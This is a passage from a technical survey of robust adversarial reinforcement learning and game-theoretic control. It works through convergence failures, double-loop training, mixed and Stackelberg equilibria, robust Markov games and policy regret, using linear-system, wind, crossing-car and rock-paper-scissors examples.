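3. Hold the controller fixed and improve the adversary in the same way.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

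The adversary has to keep learning because a controller trained against a fixed one could memorize its pushes. A cap on the adversary's force takes the place of an uncertainty set. With a cap of zero, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can always prevent the robot from doing its task.

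Pinto and colleagues' method aims for an equilibrium, where neither the controller nor the adversary can do better by changing its policy alone. They cite earlier proofs that the game has an equilibrium and that its value is the same whichever side commits first. Computing the equilibrium exactly takes time that grows exponentially with the number of actions, so they alternate between training one policy and training the other. They did not prove that this reaches the equilibrium, though their controllers did well in simulation.

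### Two failures in a linear system

Linear systems are a useful test because control theory already provides the right answer. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied the alternating scheme to systems of the form

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Cw_t,\qquad u_t=-Kx_t,\qquad w_t=-Lx_t$$

The controller adjusts $K$ and the adversary adjusts $L$. The controller tries to lower the sum of $x^\top Qx+u^\top R_uu-w^\top R_ww$ over all steps, and the adversary tries to raise it. The matrix $R_w$ penalizes the adversary for disturbances, as $\gamma^2$ did in the H-infinity game. Both players receive exact gradients, so sampling noise cannot explain a failure.

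In their one-state example, $A=2.7$, $B=-0.45$, $C=-0.15$, $Q=R_u=1$ and $R_w=2.0736$. Each step multiplies the state by $2.7+0.45K+0.15L$. The equilibrium is at $K=-5.50$ and $L=0.88$.

Without an adversary, the system is stable for any $K$ between −8.22 and −3.78. At $K=-4.6$, the state shrinks to 63% of its size at each step, so this looks like a reasonable starting point. If $K$ stays there while the adversary improves from $L=0$, the adversary receives a reward of $(22.16-2.07L^2)\,x^2$ per step. At $L=2.47$ the state stops shrinking and the adversary still receives about $9.5x^2$ per step, so its total reward has no upper limit. Each improvement therefore moves $L$ towards this value and then past it. Zhang, Hu and Başar observed this even with a step size of $10^{-10}$. Once the loop is unstable, the cost is no longer well defined and training cannot continue.

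Starting at $K=-6.6$ avoids this failure, but another occurs when the controller updates. With 100 updates, the adversary converges to its best response, $L=-2.56$, and the loop stays stable. With $L$ held at −2.56, the controller's cost per step is $(K^2-12.6)\,x^2$, because the formula subtracts the cost of the adversary's disturbance. Once $K$ rises above −3.55, the cost per step is negative, and a larger state lowers it further. The total cost falls without limit as $K$ approaches −2.92, where the loop becomes unstable. Gradient descent moves $K$ directly toward this value, and smaller steps only delay the instability.

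Neither failure carries over exactly to RARL, because Pinto and colleagues cap the adversary's force instead of penalizing it. A bounded force cannot destabilize a stable linear loop. At $K=-4.6$, an adversary limited to a force of 1 can hold the state about 0.4 from zero, but no further. And a controller that isn't rewarded for the adversary's effort has no reason to let the state grow. The examples apply more directly to methods that penalize the disturbance, such as Morimoto and Doya's. They still show that improving each player in turn can make the pair worse, even with perfect information. In a nonlinear task such as balancing a pole, a capped force can also make the pole fall.

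### Robust stability and the double loop

The difference between the two starting points is what Zhang, Hu and Başar call robust stability. A rule $K$ is robustly stable if it meets two conditions. It must stabilize the system without an adversary, and the Riccati equation for its worst-case cost,

$$P=Q+K^\top R_uK+(A-BK)^\top\left[P+PC(R_w-C^\top PC)^{-1}C^\top P\right](A-BK)$$

must have a solution with $P\succeq0$ and $R_w-C^\top PC\succ0$. The adversary then has a single best response among those that keep the loop stable, and the worst-case cost is finite. An equivalent test uses the worst-case gain. With one state, the gain must be below $\sqrt{R_w}$, here 1.44.

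| $K$ | State multiplier without an adversary | Worst-case gain | Adversary's best response | State multiplier with that response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 0.63 | 1.91 | None | – |
| −5.50 (equilibrium) | 0.23 | 1.08 | $L=0.88$ | 0.36 |
| −6.6 | −0.27 | 1.37 | $L=-2.56$ | −0.65 |

The robustly stable rules run from about −6.66 to −4.95, which is less than half of the stable range.

The double-loop method changes how often each player updates. It starts the adversary from no disturbance and trains it until it reaches its best response to the current controller. The controller then takes one gradient step, and the adversary starts again from no disturbance.

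This works because a tiny change to the adversary's rule has almost no effect on the cost when that rule is already a best response to the controller. The controller's gradient with $L$ held fixed is therefore also the gradient of its worst-case cost, so a small step lowers that cost. In the failed run with 100 updates per player, this was true only of the controller's first step, and the other 99 lowered the cost against an outdated adversary.

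The step also has to be small enough. Zhang, Hu and Başar prove that if $K$ is robustly stable and the step size is below a limit they calculate, the next $K$ is also robustly stable. The next worst case is then finite, so the method can continue. In the one-state example, the largest permitted steps take $K$ from −6.6 to −5.78, then −5.52, then −5.50. For a starting state of 1, the worst-case cost falls from 54.1 to 35.0 after one step and to 34.0 after two. In general, the error after $N$ controller steps is at most proportional to $1/N$.

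The proof assumes linear dynamics, quadratic costs, a controller that observes the whole state, exact gradients and a robustly stable starting controller. The designer may not have such a controller, so Zhang, Hu and Başar propose finding one by lowering the worst-case gain directly. Starting from $K=-4.6$, their program estimated how the gain changes with $K$ and adjusted $K$ in small steps until the gain fell below the limit. From there, even a simple scheme in which each player updates once per round reached the equilibrium. This method requires a way to measure the gain, from a model or data, and has no convergence proof of its own.

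In the simulations, alternating single updates between the agent and the adversary also worked from most robustly stable starting points, and so did updating both simultaneously. Some runs with several adversary updates per round failed from such starting points, so a robustly stable start does not guarantee success. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025), which designs a controller for a four-rotor drone, still alternates single updates.

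The NeurIPS reviewers of *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) differed on how much this linear theory contributes. One noted that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice and asked why a designer who knows the matrices would not use classical robust control. Another objected that the paper never rigorously proves that robust stability is necessary. Zhang, Hu and Başar claim only that it is almost necessary.

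Three later results remove the need for a known model, though all depend on linearity. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2021), in *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL*, prove that a nested method reaches the linear equilibrium from data alone. *An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2026) estimates the dynamics while the system runs and uses only models for which the game has a solution. Its proof assumes that the inputs keep varying enough to reveal every part of the dynamics, and the paper leaves relaxing or justifying this assumption to future work. *Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Zero-Sum Games* (2026) drops the learned value function, which means 5,050 fewer parameters for a system with 100 state variables.

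### One adversary or a mixture

Training against a single adversary may also leave a policy unprepared for other conditions, however well that adversary learns. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the wind always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north. When the wind stops or changes direction, leaning north may make the robot fall.

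Suppose the robot earns these points:

| Robot's policy | North wind | South wind |
|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 10 | 0 |
| Lean south | 0 | 10 |
| Walk carefully | 6 | 6 |

Careful walking is the max-min policy because it guarantees 6 points, but RARL may never find it. The robot's best response to a north wind is to lean north, so the adversary switches to a south wind, the robot leans south, and the cycle repeats. No pairing of one robot policy with one wind direction is an equilibrium, because one side always gains by changing. The robot earns 10 if the adversary commits first but 6 if the robot does. Pinto and colleagues rely on these two values being equal, but here they differ.

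If the adversary picks a direction at random before each run, with equal chances, leaning either way earns 5 on average and careful walking earns 6, so neither side can gain by changing. This is a mixed equilibrium, in which at least one side draws its policy from a probability distribution.

The robot may need a mixture too. If careful walking earned only 4 points, the most that any single policy could guarantee, the max-min over single policies, would be 4. A robot that tossed a coin between leaning north and leaning south would earn 5 on average whatever the wind did, so the max-min over mixtures would be 5.

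Randomizing the adversary's actions does not solve this. Learned policies in robotics usually draw each action from a Gaussian distribution with a single mean. The robot can still cancel that mean if the spread is small. If the spread is large and the mean is zero, the wind changes at every step and mostly cancels itself, like the random pushes in the H-infinity example, so the robot never learns that a strong wind may persist.

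Theorems that guarantee an equilibrium exists do not establish that training converges. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) states the usual theorem, which covers games with finitely many states and actions and lets players randomize among actions in any proportions. A Gaussian policy is more restricted, and cannot, for example, put half its weight on a strong north wind and half on a strong south wind. Vinitsky and colleagues address this by training against a population of adversaries and picking one at random for each run.

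### Adding noise to escape bad solutions

Even when a single-policy equilibrium exists, gradient training may stop elsewhere. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, show this with a game in which each player has one parameter. The controller picks $\theta$ to maximize, and the adversary picks $\omega$ to minimize,

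$$f(\theta,\omega)=\theta^2\omega^2-\theta\omega$$

The equilibrium is at $\theta=\omega=0$, where the score is 0. Both gradients also vanish wherever $\theta\omega=0.5$, where the score is −0.25, the lowest the adversary can make it. Any small change to $\theta$ would raise the score, but the controller does not move because its gradient is zero. If training starts at $\theta=\omega=1$ and takes very small steps, it stops at $\theta=1.37$ and $\omega=0.37$, although the controller could guarantee 0 by setting $\theta=0$. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that every start with $\theta\omega>0.5$ ends on the curve $\theta\omega=0.5$. Using second derivatives does not help, since Newton's method keeps $\theta\omega$ constant.

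A large network may contain many pairs of parameters that behave like this. Kamalaruban and colleagues argue that training must start close enough to the equilibrium for every such pair. If there were 20 pairs and each independently had a 50% chance of starting close enough, the chance that all of them would is about one in a million.

They propose Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each update:

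$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\nabla_\theta f+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\epsilon\,\xi$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the noise and $\xi$ is a fresh Gaussian draw. The adversary's update has a minus sign before the gradient. In theory, the parameters then range over a distribution, so the method aims for a mixed equilibrium. In the two-parameter game, Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that parameters that start on the bad curve move closer to the equilibrium on average. This result covers escape from one kind of trap and does not prove convergence for a neural network. The theoretical method would need infinite computing power, so the practical version simplifies it and outputs one set of parameters for each player. They say they are claiming more stable training, not that a mixed equilibrium is a better goal.

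*Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Langevin dynamics to solve the adversary's problem in a robust Markov decision process. For a fixed policy, the method converges on average to the true worst case, even when the uncertainty set is not rectangular. Finding this worst case is NP-hard in general, so convergence is unlikely to be fast in every case.

Other work extends the double loop to these processes. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) recomputes the worst transition probabilities before each policy update, for one family of non-rectangular uncertainty sets. Its iteration bound grows as $1/\varepsilon^8$, so halving the permitted error $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound by 256. In *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the number of policy updates grows only with the logarithm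 of $1/\varepsilon$, so halving the error adds a fixed number of updates. Both proofs require the inner loop to come close to the true worst case, which nobody can guarantee for a neural adversary.

### Training the controller as the leader

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits first and a follower responds. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, argue that this suits robust learning better than a game of simultaneous moves, because designers choose a policy before it faces the conditions in which it will be used. The order of moves matters for neural networks because the score is neither convex nor concave in the weights, so max-min and min-max generally differ, as they did in the wind example.

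Write $F(\theta,\psi)$ for the controller's expected reward, where $\psi$ is the adversary's parameters and $r(\theta)$ its best response. The leader follows the gradient

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta}+\frac{dr}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial\psi}$$

The second term accounts for how the adversary would change its response, and ordinary alternating training leaves it out. If the rewards are exact opposites and the adversary has reached its best response, $\partial F/\partial\psi$ is zero and the term disappears, so the double-loop method is already a Stackelberg method. The term matters when the adversary is still learning or the rewards are not exact opposites.

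Huang and colleagues train the adversary to maximize $-\alpha F+(1-\alpha)V^*$, where $F$ is the controller's reward and $V^*$ is the highest reward that any controller could earn in the adversary's environment. With $\alpha=1$ this is the max-min adversary, and with $\alpha=0.5$ it maximizes the controller's regret. Making the task impossible also lowers $V^*$, so the adversary gains less by doing it. In practice a third network estimates $V^*$, and the adversary may exploit errors in the estimate.

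This method has a local convergence guarantee, meaning that training converges to a solution of a certain kind if it starts near that solution and the functions are smooth enough. Theory is even less developed for followers with their own goals. *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2026) reports that earlier results were either local or relied on strong assumptions, such as a follower that ignores the future. The paper proves a finite-time bound for a method that updates a value for each combination of state and actions, under a relaxed condition on the policies. Such a condition could matter a great deal for commuters who adapt to automated cars, because their responses may not satisfy it.

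*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) found that adversarial training of several cooperating agents was quite unstable, and then adopted leader-follower training. It hypothesized that the instability came from agents updating simultaneously and from abrupt changes in the adversarial penalty.

### Guarantees that cover neural networks

In *MAGICS*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove a local convergence result for the kind of neural networks that robots use. Their method trains a controller, an adversary and a critic that estimates the value function. The adversary learns fastest and the critic slowest, which roughly imitates the nested loops of the linear method. If all three networks start close enough to a suitable equilibrium and the adversary learns fast enough relative to the controller, training converges to that equilibrium with probability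 one. Stationary points of the wrong kind become unstable, so small random errors push training away from them.

The proof requires smooth functions, learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace and gradient errors that average to zero. It does not establish how close to a solution training must start, and randomly initialized networks are not guaranteed to be close enough. One version also approximates the second derivatives, because computing them exactly makes each critic update take about 10 times as much computation. This approximation may introduce errors that do not average to zero.

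The equilibrium is also local, so the adversary may still miss a far worse attack, as Morimoto and Doya's disturber could. In the wind example, the adversary can keep adjusting a north wind without ever trying a south wind. The controller then has no max-min guarantee, even though training has converged.

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove that alternating updates from random starting weights reach an approximate equilibrium with high probability in certain games between two-layer networks. They believe this is the first global result for games between such networks. The score can be a complicated function of the weights, provided it is a simple function of the networks' outputs. Each player's own term must be strongly curved, and the interaction must be linear in each player's output. The networks must also be very wide, with the required width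 growing roughly as $n^3/d$ for $n$ training examples and $d$ inputs. For 1,000 examples and 10 inputs, that is about 100 million units, before constants, whereas Pinto and colleagues used 64 units in each hidden layer.

Width is probably the smaller obstacle to applying the theorem to control. Each action changes the states that follow, so the reward for a whole run depends on products of many successive outputs and is rarely linear in the adversary's outputs. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of training examples, but a robot's data change as both policies change. The theorem therefore helps explain why simple training can succeed in some adversarial problems, but it does not cover RARL.

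*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) proves that its alternating updates converge to an equilibrium in an idealized game. Each idealized update shrinks the distance to the solution, much like applying the robust Bellman equation. The proof does not extend to the networks that implement the method, whose updates are only approximate.

A designer can still test a controller after training. For a linear controller, a computer can calculate the worst-case gain, and the result is valid regardless of how training went. No comparable calculation exists for most neural policies, so designers usually freeze the controller and train a new adversary against it. If this adversary cuts the reward from 10 to 3, the worst case is 3 or lower. If it cuts the reward only to 9, the controller may be robust, or the adversary may have learned badly.

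## Theory for other agents that adapt but are not hostile

Testing a fixed controller against a newly trained adversary measures how much harm an opponent could do, but not how well the controller would perform around a commuter who learns its behaviour to get to work sooner. The theory for agents that adapt but are not hostile is newer than the worst-case theory, and its guarantees depend on assumptions about how those agents respond.

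### What the uncertainty set leaves out

Let $m(\pi)$ be the model that describes the system once the counterparts have adapted to policy $\pi$. The designer would like to maximize $J(\pi,m(\pi))$. The max-min objective uses the same uncertainty set $U$ for every policy, and this set does not represent how the counterparts' behaviour depends on the controller's or what goals the counterparts have. A driver who swerves into the controlled car against their own interest is therefore considered as possible as one who brakes.

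If $m(\pi)$ lies inside $U$ for every policy, the max-min value is a lower bound on the real reward. But this bound may be far too low, and the policy that achieves it may be a poor choice against the counterpart's actual response.

If $m(\pi)$ lies outside $U$, the guarantee does not apply. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes how mutual adaptation can cause this. A small disturbance changes one agent's behaviour, the others adjust, and their adjustments change the first agent's situation again. Suppose a disturbance shifts one driver's habits by 0.05 on some scale, and each of two drivers then shifts by 0.8 times the other's total shift. The first driver's total shift is $0.05/(1-0.8^2)=0.14$ and the other's is 0.11. A set with a radius of 0.1, twice the original disturbance, contains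 neither driver's final behaviour.

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts learning methods by how they treat other agents that change. Some methods ignore the change, and some forget old data. Others learn a model of the opponent, assume the opponent is modelling the learner, or prepare for a particular kind of opponent, as max-min control does.

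### A crossing game

Two cars approach a narrow crossing from different sides, and each can go or yield. The table gives the controller's points first and the counterpart's second.

| | Counterpart goes | Counterpart yields |
|---|---|---|
| Controller goes | −10, −10 | 3, 0 |
| Controller yields | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

The worst result of going is −10 and the worst result of yielding is 0, so the max-min controller yields and earns 0. Randomizing does not help, because a controller that goes with probability $p$ earns $-10p$ if the counterpart goes.

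Now suppose that the controller commits to going and the counterpart knows this. The counterpart's best response is to yield, which earns it 0 instead of −10, and the controller earns 3. This is the Stackelberg game from the analysis of adversarial training, except that the follower has its own goals. The max-min controller misses these 3 points because it assumes an opponent that would accept a loss of 10 to inflict a loss on the controller.

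If both cars have max-min controllers, both yield and neither crosses. Yielding is the right choice against a hostile opponent, but neither car is hostile. One car could have crossed without making the other worse off.

Commitment is dangerous because a counterpart that has not noticed the policy, or does not believe it, may go as well, and the controller then earns −10. If the counterpart goes with probability $q$, going earns $3-13q$ on average, so it beats yielding only when $q$ is below 3/13, or about 23%. A counterpart that learns from one collision may yield from then on, and four later crossings would make up for the loss. But at a busy junction the next driver is usually a different one, who may not have learned to yield. If two manufacturers both commit their cars to going, the cars collide every time they meet.

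Commitment therefore works best when the counterpart can see the policy in advance and mistakes do little harm. Finding the best policy to commit to is also NP-hard in games with many states, according to a proof cited by Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*.

### Robust Markov games

A Markov game extends a Markov decision process to several agents. The next state and each agent's reward depend on what all the agents do. In a robust Markov game, every agent $i$ also has its own uncertainty set $U_i$ of transition probabilities, and it judges a joint policy $\pi$ by its own worst case:

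$$V_i^{\pi}=\min_{P\in U_i}V_i^{\pi,P}$$

In a robust Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise its own worst-case value by changing its policy alone. Each agent prepares for the worst environment but expects the others to pursue their own rewards, whereas a single agent's max-min problem leaves out the other agents' goals.

A game between agents with exactly opposed interests can stop being zero-sum when each agent plans for its own worst case. Suppose a coin decides whether player 1 wins a point from player 2 or loses one, and each player knows only that the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. Each player's worst case is −0.2, because each assumes a different coin, so the two values add up to −0.4 instead of zero. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (Roch and Wang, 2026) points out that this removes the equality of max-min and min-max, which the usual proofs for zero-sum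 games rely on.

Earlier work proved that equilibria still exist in games with a fixed number of steps and in games with discounted rewards. Roch and Wang study the long-run average reward, where later rewards count as much as early ones. They construct a zero-sum game with three states and two actions that has no robust equilibrium in stationary policies, meaning policies that depend only on the current state. In this game, a small change of policy can let the adversary trap the system in a different group of states. An equilibrium exists if every state remains reachable from every other under all policies and all permitted transition probabilities, and Roch and Wang also prove existence under a somewhat weaker condition.

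*Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) cites a proof that finding a robust Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even for two players with opposed and uncertain rewards. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any PPAD-hard problem. Most algorithms are therefore designed to find a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a joint recommendation and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. A traffic light at the crossing is such a mediator. If it lets each car go half the time, each earns 1.5 points on average. A driver who ignored the light would earn $0.5\times3-0.5\times10=-3.5$ by always going, or 0 by always yielding.

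These results are less useful to a designer who controls only one of the cars. Without a light, the crossing game has two equilibria in which one car always goes and the other always yields. In a third, each car goes with probability 3/13 and earns 0 on average, and the cars collide in about 5% of encounters. The theory doesn't determine which equilibrium the other driver expects. Applying it also requires knowing the other driver's reward and uncertainty set, and the designer is unlikely to know either.

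### The environment and the other agents

Uncertainty about the environment concerns what happens after everyone has acted. Suppose ice can make a driver who intends to yield slide into the crossing with a probability of up to 0.1. A controller that goes then earns at least $0.9\times3-0.1\times10=1.7$ on average, so going is still worthwhile. If the driver's intention is also uncertain and the set of possible drivers includes some who always go, the worst case is −10 and the controller yields.

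The standard robust Markov game covers only uncertainty about how the environment responds to the agents' actions. It places a separate uncertainty set around the nominal transition probabilities for each joint action, which is a combination of all agents' actions. The equilibrium, not the uncertainty set, determines the other agents' policies.

Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose fictitious uncertainty sets, which cover uncertainty about both the environment and the other agents' behaviour. For each of an agent's own actions, they average the nominal transition probabilities over the actions the other agents would take under their policies, then allow any distribution within some radius of this average. From that agent's viewpoint, the adversary can therefore alter both the environment and the others'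 behaviour.

An example from Wang shows that the order of averaging and minimizing matters. Two next states are worth 0 and 1. The other agents choose with equal probability between two actions, one leading to each state. The adversary can move up to 0.5 of the total probability from one state to the other. If it acts separately after each joint action, the worst values are 0 and 0.5, for an average of 0.25. It gains nothing by moving probability after the bad action, because the value there is already 0. If it acts on the averaged distribution, which puts 0.5 on each state, it can move all the probability from the good state to the bad one, and the value is 0, as if the other agents always chose the bad action.

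Shi and colleagues justify this pessimism with experiments in behavioural economics, in which people judged the risk of the combined outcome of others' choices rather than assessing each possible choice separately. This evidence supports the sets as a description of how people decide, but does not show whether they make a car safer. Shi and colleagues also prove that robust Nash equilibria exist for their sets, and the centre of each set moves when the other agents change their policies. However, each agent still holds the others' policies fixed when it computes its best response, so the calculation leaves out what the controller could gain by committing first.

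### How many samples an equilibrium takes

Learning a robust equilibrium from a simulator used to require data on every joint action. Ten agents with five actions each have about 10 million joint actions, and twenty such agents have about 95 trillion. Researchers call this growth the curse of multiagency.

The table shows upper bounds, compiled by Wang, on the samples needed for a robust coarse correlated equilibrium in which no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. $S$ is the number of states, $H$ the number of steps, $A_i$ the number of actions of agent $i$ and $A_*$ the largest of these. $D$ is the smaller of $H$ and the reciprocal of the smallest radius. The last two columns assume five actions per agent, ten steps, a radius of 0.1 and $\varepsilon=1$, where the maximum total reward is 10. They leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

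| Uncertainty set and method | Bound | Per state, 10 agents | Per state, 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around each joint action, earlier method | $SH^3D\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{11}$ | $10^{18}$ |
| Around each joint action, Wang's method | $SA_*H^5D^4/\varepsilon^4$ | $5\times10^9$ | $5\times10^9$ |
| Fictitious sets | $SH^6D\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^4$ | $5\times10^8$ | $10^9$ |

The bound for fictitious sets was the first to avoid the exponential growth for total-variation sets, and it did so by changing the sets. Wang's method keeps the standard sets. The agents play against each other repeatedly in the simulator, and the method draws a batch of samples only for the joint action they choose. It needs a batch because a worst case depends on the whole distribution of next states, which cannot be estimated from a single sample. These batches are also the reason for $\varepsilon^4$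 in the bound. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ and ten agents, the earlier method's bound is lower.

*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) extends the fictitious sets to problems with too many states to list. It describes each agent's situation with $d$ numerical features and obtains a bound of $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$, where $H$ is the number of steps. With ten steps, $H^9$ alone is a billion, so the result establishes a growth rate but is far from a practical recipe.

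All these counts assume a simulator that can start from any state. Farhat and colleagues study agents that must learn by interacting in the nominal environment, and prove that this can fail when the worst case leads to states that never occur there. No algorithm can then learn what to do in those states, and the total shortfall grows in proportion to the number of episodes. They give an algorithm with a guarantee for cases without such unseen states, but its bound again grows with the number of joint actions.

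### Policy regret

An equilibrium is a property of all the agents together. Policy regret measures how one learner has done beside a counterpart that reacts to it. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, were apparently the first to study it in Markov games. Their counterpart chooses its policy in episode $t$ by a function $f_t$ of all the policies that the learner has used so far, including the current one. If $V(\pi,\sigma)$ is the learner's expected reward when it plays $\pi$ and the counterpart plays $\sigma$, the policy regret after $T$ episodes is

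$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[V\big(\pi,f_t(\pi,\dots,\pi)\big)-V\big(\pi_t,f_t(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_t)\big)\right]$$

Policy regret measures how much better the learner would have done by using the best fixed policy from the start, taking into account how the counterpart would have responded to that policy. External regret, which is more common, keeps the counterpart's actual behaviour and changes only the learner's.

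External regret and policy regret can differ greatly. Suppose a controller yields at the crossing 100 times to a driver who always goes, having learned that the controller always yields. The external regret is 0 because yielding is the best action against a driver who goes. If the driver would have responded at once to a controller that always went, that controller would have earned 3 points each time, so the policy regret is 300. If the driver had needed one collision to notice the change, the policy regret would be 287.

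The benchmark for policy regret is the reward of the best fixed policy, which depends on how the counterpart behaves. If the counterpart always minimizes the learner's reward, the benchmark is the max-min value. If the counterpart always chooses what is best for itself, the benchmark is the reward of the best Stackelberg commitment. A learner with low policy regret therefore does nearly as well as the appropriate benchmark, without knowing in advance which kind of counterpart it faces.

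No learner can achieve this against every counterpart. Suppose the controller can approach the crossing slowly or briskly. One driver always gives way if the first approach was slow and never does otherwise, while another driver does the reverse. The controller earns 3 points when the driver gives way and 0 when it does not. Whichever approach the controller tries first, one of these drivers will never give way afterwards, and with that driver the controller loses 3 points per encounter compared with starting the other way. Choosing the first approach by coin toss still loses 1.5 points per encounter on average with either driver. The regret grows linearly, so more experience never brings the learner closer to the best policy. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that such a counterpart exists for every learner, and the counterpart they construct also relies on its memory of the first episode.

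They then add restrictions until learning becomes possible:

| Restriction on the counterpart | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| It remembers only the last $m$ policies | It may change how it responds from one episode to the next, and the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps |
| Its rule for responding also stays the same | Its responses to similar policies may be unrelated, so the learner may have to try every policy |
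| It also responds similarly to similar policies | Regret grows only as $\sqrt T$ |

The middle row is a serious obstacle. With two actions, ten states and five steps, there are $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) deterministic policies. The last restriction lets the learner draw conclusions about policies it has not tried.

Under all three restrictions, the average regret per episode falls to half when the number of episodes quadruples. For $m=1$ and $B$ actions for the counterpart, the bound is of the order of

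$$H^3S^2AB+\sqrt{H^5SA^2B\,T}$$

In the example with ten states, five steps and two actions on each side, the bound is $50{,}000+500\sqrt T$. Total reward over $T$ episodes cannot exceed $5T$, so the bound is informative only after about 26,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Collisions during those episodes count as ordinary losses.

A motivating example in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) is a self-driving car among drivers who adapt to it. In the paper's setting, the learner sees only part of the state and none of the counterpart's actions. Arora's algorithm keeps one policy for a stretch of episodes, because a counterpart that remembers the last $m$ policies settles into a steady response only after seeing the same one $m$ times. It ends the stretch early if the data contradict the model used to choose that policy.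 Regret again grows as $\sqrt T$, and a matching lower bound shows no algorithm can improve on this rate. The method also works when the counterpart's memory is unlimited but fades at a constant rate, which seems closer to how people remember.

Arora's guarantee requires the counterpart's behaviour to change by at most a fixed multiple of the change it sees in the learner's policy. A perfectly rational driver at the crossing violates this condition, because that driver goes if the controller goes less than 23% of the time and yields if it goes more often. A tiny policy change near 23% therefore reverses the driver's response. Human drivers differ and make mistakes, which probably smooths their average response, but two copies of the same software could both switch abruptly at the same point.

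### Between trusting a model and guarding against error

A learner that has observed its opponent for some time can model it and play the best response to that model. According to *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014), this can leave the learner open to exploitation by other opponents, or by the same opponent if the model is inaccurate. In 2007, Johanson and colleagues proposed the restricted Nash response as a compromise for poker. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) defines it as the learner's equilibrium policy in a modified game, where the opponent must follow a fixed model with probability $p$ and plays freely with probability $1-p$. Only the opponent knows which applies. The policy does not depend on the model at $p=0$ and is a best response to it at $p=1$.

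For example, in rock, paper, scissors, suppose a win earns 1 point and a loss subtracts 1. Suppose also that the model predicts rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Value of $p$ | Policy (rock, paper, scissors) | Average if the model is right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.67 to 0.89 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Above 0.89 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | −1 |

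The middle policy gets two thirds of the possible gain with one third of the risk. A learner could get the same gain by playing the equal mixture a third of the time and paper the rest of the time, but its worst case would be −0.67. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) reports the same advantage in large games, where its robust responses significantly outperformed a simple blend of equilibrium and best response.

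*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes that the restricted response is also the best response to the model among all policies whose worst-case loss stays below some limit. A designer can therefore choose an acceptable loss without interpreting $p$ as a literal probability. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) ties $p$ to the learner's confidence in a model that it builds during play, so the learner starts cautiously and exploits more as evidence accumulates.

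More evidence about an opponent does not help if the opponent is producing it to mislead the learner. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes an opponent who plays very conservatively at first, then becomes aggressive once the learner has started to exploit this. A commuter might behave similarly without intending to deceive, driving carefully around unfamiliar cars and more boldly later.

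In a zero-sum game, the free opponent is hostile. This assumption is wrong for a commuter, and it makes a large difference at the crossing. Suppose the driver follows the model with probability $p$ and is otherwise free. If the model has the driver yielding 90% of the time, going earns the controller 1.7 points on average against a driver who follows it. If the free driver is hostile and always goes, going earns $1.7p-10(1-p)$ overall, so the controller should go only when $p$ is above 0.85. *Safe Equilibrium* extends the idea to games that are not zero-sum, where the free opponent does what is best for itself. A free driver who expects the controller to go will yield, so going earns $1.7p+3(1-p)$, which is positive for every $p$. But when $p$ is below 0.85, there is also an equilibrium in which the free driver goes and the controller yields, so the outcome depends on who each expects to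 yield.

### When the environment reacts to the deployed policy

In performative reinforcement learning, Mandal and colleagues write the transition probabilities and rewards directly as functions of the deployed policy, like $m(\pi)$ above, without modelling the counterpart's reasoning. In one of their examples, the arrival of an autonomous vehicle changes how pedestrians and other cars behave.
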